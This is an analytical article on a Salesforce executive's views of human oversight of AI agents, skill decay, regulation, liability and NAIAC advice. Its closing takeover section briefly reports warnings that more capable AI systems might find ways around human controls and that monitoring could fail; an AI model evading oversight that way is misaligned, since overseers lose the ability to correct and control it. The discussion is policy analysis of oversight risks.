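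For tasks that pass the test, Goldman likes a law firm partner's comparison of agents to junior employees, who start with a small job and get a wider scope depending on how they do. This approach is sensible for frequent tasks whose results are easy to check. But correct answers to 5,000 questions about filing status are no evidence that an agent can spot a rare legal problem.

Goldman's "should" also mixes ethics with business. She gave regulation and the chance to "deepen customer value" as reasons for having a human answer tax strategy questions. She similarly warned that a company whose AI deflects every call might lose customers who wanted to talk to a person. But a company has less business reason to provide a human for customers it isn't afraid of losing, such as those who bring in little money or have nowhere else to go, and they may need one just as much.

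Goldman often wants people to think before they use AI, an approach her team has started calling "human goes first". On CXOTalk, she gave the example of IKEA, whose designers asked AI for a new kind of couch and kept getting the same clichéd, boxy design. They then worked out their own ideas, such as a campfire and a gathering space, before going back to the AI. The resulting couch had an aluminium frame, weighed about 10 pounds and ended up in a museum exhibit.

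The couch is only one successful example, but the method also has independent support. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on anchoring, which found that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own. A loan officer could use the same method by writing down their view of an application before opening the AI's recommendation. This would take an extra minute or two per file, and a manager could later compare the officer's view with the recommendation.

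### Overreliance and skill decay

Goldman told CXOTalk that overreliance and "skill decay" are real problems. Salesforce was more optimistic in *A New Definition of Smart*, where it said that AI enhances people's thinking instead of diminishing it when properly integrated into work. Salesforce has also said that its researchers are studying knowledge workers to see whether agents weaken existing skills. Announcing a study doesn't answer that question, so for now the useful evidence comes from other sources.

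Most of that evidence favours Goldman's view over the company's:

- Doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies became substantially worse at the task, according to a study described in *Brainrot* (2026).
- Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, ran a trial with 573 consultants. Those with ChatGPT did better at unfamiliar data science tasks, but afterwards they were no better at answering technical questions without it.
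- In a trial with 52 software developers, AI help lowered their scores on a test of comprehension, except when they used it for explanations, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026).

The exception in the last trial suggests that how people use AI matters a great deal. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school maths students that suggests the same. Students with an unrestricted chatbot scored 48% higher in practice than those without AI, but 17% lower in an exam without it. Students whose AI tutor made them work through the problems improved by 127% in practice and did not do worse in the exam. Another field study in the article suggested that inexperienced employees kept what they had learned with AI's help.

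Agents are a harder case than chatbots because they are meant to take over the whole task. *Competitive and Complementary Tools* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 53 studies of people who stopped using a skill. The average loss grew from almost nothing to about 1.4 standard deviations after a year, which is very large. A curve fitted to those results implies that half of the eventual loss in cognitive skills comes within about seven weeks. An accountant who hands every routine return to an agent in January could be noticeably rusty by March. This is an extrapolation from studies of disuse in general, and an accountant who handles the hard cases still gets some practice.

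Supervising an agent takes both skill and attention. In a survey of 319 workers by Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon researchers, those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking about its output, according to Campus Technology's *Study* (2025). The findings are self-reported, and people may simply relax when the AI is good at the task. Mitchell and colleagues describe a more worrying pattern, "approval fatigue", in which users who approve one request after another stop looking at what they approve.

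In the invented tax example, if tired staff let through a quarter of the real errors among the 650 flagged conversations, they would find 120 instead of 160. The total number of missed errors would double from 40 to 80, even though the alerts would look just as good as before.

Mitchell and colleagues criticise Salesforce by name for discussing the human's role without considering how people behave over long periods of supervision. Goldman's deliberate pauses are a partial answer, and the paper also recommends well-placed friction. But pauses that come too often cause the fatigue they are supposed to prevent. The paper also says employers should rotate reviewers, train them to notice their own fatigue and help them keep up their skills in the underlying work. A firm that counts only the hours its agents save has little reason to pay for these steps.

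### Salesforce's own support staff

In June 2025, Goldman, Castillo Martinez and colleagues wrote in *Salesforce's Blueprint for the Human-AI Collaborative Workplace* that companies were discovering the value of agents "not as replacements" but as additions to their workforce. Benioff later confirmed that Salesforce itself had cut 4,000 customer support positions in 2025 after deploying Agentforce. Support staff fell from 9,000 to about 5,000, and AI agents now handle about half of customer interactions, according to Digital Watch's *Salesforce cuts 4,000 support jobs as AI handles half of customer queries*.

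Salesforce can cut a position without dismissing the person in it, and it has published accounts of support workers who moved elsewhere in the company, including a support engineer who was uneasy about a job in contract renewals but came to like it. These accounts don't show how many of the 4,000 stayed. Even if most did, the agents replaced the support jobs, so "not as replacements" is a poor description of what happened in that department.

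The cuts also matter for supervision. New support workers learn the product by answering routine questions, and in a few years somebody will have to handle the cases that agents escalate. Salesforce's head for the UK and Ireland, Zahra Bahrololoumi, has stressed the importance of bringing newcomers into the workforce, according to TechRadar. To do that, a company probably has to give trainees some routine cases that an agent could have handled more cheaply.

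### Who steers when AI informs the leader?

During the CXOTalk interview, a viewer named Swami Vaidyanathan asked Goldman who really sets a company's strategy if AI shapes the information its leader relies on. He also asked how people can stay at the helm "in any meaningful sense" when AI gathers information faster than they can process it.

Goldman said that smart companies choose the data they give the AI, supervise its output and hold people accountable for the results, and she also mentioned the deliberate pauses. When the host pressed her on who is at the helm, she replied, "we are. We have to be." Her reply was about who ought to be in charge, which doesn't answer the host's question about whether people actually are.

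Choosing the data helps with accuracy but leaves much of the problem unsolved. Suppose an AI summarises 50,000 customer comments and reports that people care most about price. Even if every comment is genuine, the summary may leave out a safety complaint from a smaller group. An executive who then approves a price cut is accountable for that decision but had no chance to consider the complaint.

Goldman's best example was Nike, which used AI to help design a shoe for a marathon runner. The runner saw that the holes in the back would collect dirt. He caught the mistake because he knew running from experience and had the shoe in front of him. An executive reading a summary often lacks both. Such experience may also become rarer, since researchers cited by HR Dive warn that managers who hand tasks such as generating ideas to AI may learn less about their job and its context.

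"Human goes first" is a better answer to Vaidyanathan than the one Goldman gave. Before asking the AI for anything, a leader could write down the decision, the main options and what would change the choice. Someone else could then read a few hundred of the original comments, chosen at random, and report separately. The AI would still influence the strategy, but the leader could compare its output with those notes and the separate report.

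## Positions on regulation and advice to the US government

Most of the controls Goldman recommends are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. In her September 2026 CXOTalk interview, a viewer named Arsalan Khan asked whether each company writing its own AI ethics would produce a hodgepodge, and what role governments should play.

### A legal floor with room to experiment

Goldman told CXOTalk that many rules already cover AI. Laws against discrimination, for example, apply "whether you're using AI or not". Newer rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. She wants "basic guardrails set kind of at a societal level", with companies and individuals experimenting within them.

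Goldman's position is hard to disagree with, partly because she left out the contested details and named no bill, regulator or penalty. Her two examples would require little change from Salesforce, because discrimination was already illegal and the company's AI policy already requires customers to disclose automated systems.

In earlier interviews, she put more weight on the role of companies. About five years into the job, she told Canadian Business that there were "no standards yet" for AI in business software and that "we're trying to create them". She said Salesforce would offer early answers and hoped others would follow. But even then she wanted governments involved, and in a comment for MIT Sloan Management Review she called for tech leaders to act "in partnership with civil society and government".

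Goldman has shifted her emphasis from companies writing the first rules to companies working within rules set by society. This probably reflects new laws more than a change in her views.

### The regulation Salesforce supports

Salesforce has been more specific than Goldman. In a July 2023 statement by Eric Loeb, its head of government affairs, Salesforce (2023) argued that obligations should rise with risk. A chatbot that teaches students to cook should face less oversight than a tool that helps to diagnose patients. Loeb also wanted:

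- privacy laws, with extra rules on using personal data to train future models;
- a way for people to understand the "why" behind an AI recommendation;
- impact assessments for high-risk systems;
- a check on whether existing law already deals with a problem before anyone writes a new one.

He accepted that licences could be useful, provided they were based on risk and took account of competition.

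In *Shaping the Future*, a white paper it sent to German members of parliament in April 2025, Salesforce (2025) asked for a "narrow" definition of high risk, but its list of high-risk uses is fairly long. The list includes running power and water systems, automated decisions on who qualifies for credit or a job, and government decisions on policing and migration. Some of Salesforce's government customers would presumably face the strictest rules.

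The company also supported the EU's AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk. Tech Monitor reported that Loeb commended the draft in September 2023, when Siemens and Airbus were criticising it as too prescriptive. Salesforce paid for Tech Monitor's travel to the event.

Salesforce has not settled some questions about agents. In the company's *Navigating Agentic AI's Future* (2025), policy director Aliki Foinikopoulou called liability a primary consideration. She asked, without giving an answer, whose law applies when an American agent deals with a Japanese one, and whether some tasks should require a handoff to a human.

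### Who answers for a hiring tool

Salesforce wants the law to distinguish three roles. A developer designs, codes or produces an AI system. A deployer uses or modifies it under its own authority. A distributor builds someone else's system into a product without substantially changing it. One company can have several roles at once.

Suppose a hospital hiring office staff buys screening software from a vendor, and the software runs on an AI lab's language model. The software ranks 600 applicants, and a recruiter interviews the top 60. A bookkeeper who took four years off to raise her children ranks 410th. She suspects that the software marks applicants down for career gaps, which would hurt women more than men.

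| Company | Role under Salesforce's proposal | What it would answer for |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Developer of the model | How it trained the model and on what data; documents on the model's limits and proper use |
| Vendor | Developer if it built the ranking; perhaps a distributor if it barely changed the model | The design of the ranking, or much less |
| Hospital | Deployer | The decision to rank people this way, the data it put in, and its own assessment of the system |

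The bookkeeper would probably start with the hospital, since discrimination law already applies to employers. If the hospital told the software to penalise gaps, the hospital is clearly at fault. If the vendor wrote that instruction, the vendor should be responsible as a developer. The hardest case is a preference that the model learned in training but that appeared only when the vendor's instructions were combined with the hospital's data. Each company could then blame the other two with some justification.

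The white paper is also unclear on whether this tool is high-risk. It lists "automated determinations of eligibility" for employment, and the hospital could say its recruiter makes the decisions. But the recruiter never looked at the other 540 applicants, so the ranking alone decided their outcomes.

### Whom this division favours

The proposal suits companies like Salesforce, which the white paper describes as an intermediary between its customers and other companies' generative models. The paper also stresses that general business tools can be low-risk and that it is "up to the customer" how to use them. In a summary of the paper, Salesforce argues that business AI differs from consumer AI because it has narrower uses, curated data and negotiated contracts. Those contracts protect the hospital but not the bookkeeper, who never signed one.

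The argument for the division is that a hospital controls whether it ranks bookkeepers with the lab's model, which the lab can't know in advance. If the lab were responsible for every use, it might refuse to serve employers, or charge prices only large ones could afford. Salesforce adds that overbroad definitions can give companies duties they can't meet.

The argument against it is that a single customer may have too little data to detect bias. Say the hospital's 600 applicants are half men and half women, and the software picks 33 men and 27 women. That difference could easily be chance, so an honest assessment by the hospital would find nothing. Across 200 such customers, the same rates would produce 6,600 men and 5,400 women, which could not plausibly be chance. Only the vendor could add up the results, but it may have promised not to look at them. Salesforce, for one, advertises strict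 rules on viewing customers' data.

A better version of the rule would make the vendor test for such gaps, using data that customers agree to share. This would fit the standard Goldman described to MIT Sloan Management Review, that companies must make sure the tools they bring to market, including tools from partners, are "safe, accurate, and ethical for all". A vendor held to that standard could not escape responsibility by calling itself a distributor. US courts may reach a similar result without a new law. In 2024, a federal judge let a discrimination case proceed against Workday, which makes hiring software, on the theory that it had acted as an agent of the employers.

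Benioff has taken a harder line on other companies' products. According to TBPN Digest's *Marc Benioff on AgentForce, Slackbot, and why AI companies must be held accountable* (2026), he argued in January 2026 that AI platforms must lose their immunity under Section 230 and face liability for harms such as teen suicides. Section 230 is the US law that generally protects websites from lawsuits over what their users post. Benioff may well be right, but makers of consumer chatbots would bear most of the cost. Goldman didn't mention liability in her September answer on regulation.

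### The White House commitments

In September 2023, Salesforce and seven other companies, including IBM and Nvidia, signed voluntary AI commitments. The Biden White House had secured the first such commitments from leading AI companies that July. In 2024, Salesforce published *Tracking Our Progress on the White House Voluntary AI Commitments*.

| Commitment | Progress Salesforce reported |
|---|---|
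| Test systems with internal and external red teams | 19 internal exercises and two external ones |
| Share information about risks | More than 20 public articles |
| Protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Security measures, described in general terms |
| Encourage outsiders to report flaws | $18.9 million for bug bounties across its products |
| Help users recognise AI-generated images and video | More than 350 ethics reviews in a year, leading to over 100 standard safeguards |
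| Report what systems can and can't do | Public documentation of product risks, and fact sheets for some predictive models |
| Research risks to society | Work on trust and safety measures, and a free software library |
| Use advanced AI on society's greatest challenges | A programme for non-profits working on climate, and principles for sustainable AI |

Some of these entries don't match the commitment beside them. An ethics review may improve a product, but it doesn't label AI-generated pictures. The fact sheets cover predictive models, although generative AI prompted the commitments. The bug bounty figure is large, but it covers all the company's technology and mostly concerns ordinary security flaws.

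Nobody enforces the commitments. Salesforce chose its own evidence and graded itself, and no regulator could fine it for a weak entry. Loeb seemed to see this problem, since he told Tech Monitor that he expected voluntary commitments to "glide path" to regulation. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023) reports that experts suggested making some of the commitments obligatory, and it mentions outside verification and licensing as further options.

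The case for voluntary promises is that companies can make them quickly, and Congress had passed no comparable law. They also give employees and journalists something specific to hold a company to. US consumer protection law can punish a company for lying about what it does, but a promise to "prioritise research" is so vague that a company could do little and still truthfully say it had kept it.

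### Goldman's time on the advisory committee

Goldman was one of the first 27 members of NAIAC, a committee with no power to make rules. The U.S. Department of Commerce appointed the members in spring 2022 for three-year terms. Twelve worked for companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Anthropic. Others came from universities, non-profits and the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

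NAIAC first met on 4 May 2022. Its *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists Goldman as a member, and by January 2026 her biography for the CES trade show described her membership in the past tense. She most likely served one full term, until about spring 2025.

Goldman chaired the Generative AI Working Group, according to her OECD biography. By early 2024 she belonged to the Safety, Trust, and Rights group, which was planning advice on privacy rules that restrict the collection of race and gender data, which agencies need to check whether their services treat people equally. The hiring example involves a similar problem.

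NAIAC's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) record that Goldman's group organised a panel on data transparency for the public meeting on 22 February, where she thanked the speakers and invited members' questions. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, suggested minimum standards for disclosing where training data comes from. Meghan Dierks of Komodo Health warned that greater openness about health data could make patients identifiable. The minutes attribute the questions only to "members", so they don't reveal Goldman's own views. They also list her as "not present" for the day's four votes, all on police use of AI.

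### Advice on models behind the frontier

NAIAC's most relevant text for a company like Salesforce is *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (October 2023). "Frontier" systems are the most advanced ones available. The committee thought governments and companies were paying too little attention to less advanced systems, which are cheaper and often easier to get. It listed three kinds of risk: people could obtain dangerous information, such as how to make a chemical weapon; they could obtain private information; or the systems could produce harmful content very quickly, whether or not anyone intended it.

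The two recommendations depend on who controls access:

1. Where a company restricts access, the White House should encourage it to extend the voluntary commitments to its less advanced systems, according to risk. The committee particularly wanted independent testing and sharing of information about risks.
2. Where anyone can use and alter a system, as with open-source models, NIST, the US standards agency, should work with universities, civil society and industry to build test environments and measurement tools.

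The committee reasoned that a company with a restricted system may already understand its risks but tends to keep the results to itself, so the remedy is to get the company to share them. An open system has no single version to test, because users can change the code and remove the guardrails. The people with the most testing experience work at private companies, where legal and technical obstacles can keep them from working on open models. Universities can work on open models more easily but often lack the experience. The committee also wanted the risks weighed against the benefits, especially for individuals and small firms that can't afford to build a model.

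The first recommendation addressed a real gap, though the committee's remedy was still voluntary. The committee noted that the commitments from several technology companies covered only models more powerful than "the current industry frontier". If that frontier moves as the technology improves, the commitments might not cover a model released next year that is stronger than anything on sale today, as long as a competitor had already released a better one.

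Goldman's role as chair makes it plausible that her group worked on this text. But it is credited only to the committee, so it is evidence of what NAIAC recommended rather than of Goldman's personal views.

### After the change of administration

In its second-year report, NAIAC matched its earlier advice to parts of Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, such as a chief AI officer in each agency and a White House AI council. The overlap doesn't necessarily mean that NAIAC influenced the order, since other people were proposing similar things.

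Donald Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, but his administration kept the chief AI officers. The companies' voluntary commitments were not law, so there was nothing to repeal, but the administration that had requested them was no longer in office. In April 2025, Salesforce reported on its risk management under another voluntary scheme, the G7's Hiroshima process.

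Early in Trump's second term, NAIAC approved ten recommendations for him, including a national AI literacy campaign and more money for NIST's AI Safety Institute, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. In June 2025, the administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By then, links on the committee's website had begun to lead to the White House's site instead, and NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists the committee's publications as archived copies. The October 2023 advice is still useful as analysis, but it was addressed to the Biden administration.

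### AI takeover and catastrophic risk

When CXOTalk's host asked whether AI taking over scares her, Goldman didn't answer directly but said she tries to approach the subject with humility, because "no one knows exactly how fast the technology is going to progress". She then discussed practical controls: security limits, hostile testing before release, and AI that people can monitor, which she called "a great concern to me". She thinks buyers should demand these controls from suppliers, and that getting them right would make people much better able to handle the emerging risks.

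This is good advice for a business buying a customer-service agent. It does less to address the risk of AI takeover, because the buyer has no say over a model that a lab uses only internally. Buyers also have most reason to pay for protection against harm to themselves, whereas a catastrophe would mostly hurt other people. Monitoring may also fail when it matters most. NAIAC warned in its findings on future risks that more sophisticated systems might find ways around human controls.

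Goldman also said she wrote her book partly to counter the idea of AI as a "godlike force" that only a couple of hundred researchers could understand. She is right that a manager can learn to supervise an agent. But if nobody knows how fast AI will progress, it isn't certain that the same supervision methods will work on much more capable systems.

NAIAC avoided the question more explicitly. In its paper on models behind the frontier, the committee took no position on how likely AI itself was to threaten humanity, as opposed to helping people threaten each other. In a two-sentence statement published the same month, *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), it said that arguments about existential risk should not detract from dealing with existing risks or crowd out discussion of AI's benefits. The committee didn't add that existing risks shouldn't crowd out existential ones, so the statement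 favors attention to existing risks and benefits even though the committee had declined to judge the existential threat.

Congress had given the committee reason to look further. Center for AI Policy's *NAIAC Public Comment* (2023) pointed out that the committee's legal remit included "progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning AI that can match or outperform people at a very wide range of tasks. The experts NAIAC heard from disagreed about how likely the long-term risks were and when they might arise, which is a fair reason not to give a probability. The committee still passed on their proposals for "kill switches" and for safety standards that high-risk products must meet before launch.
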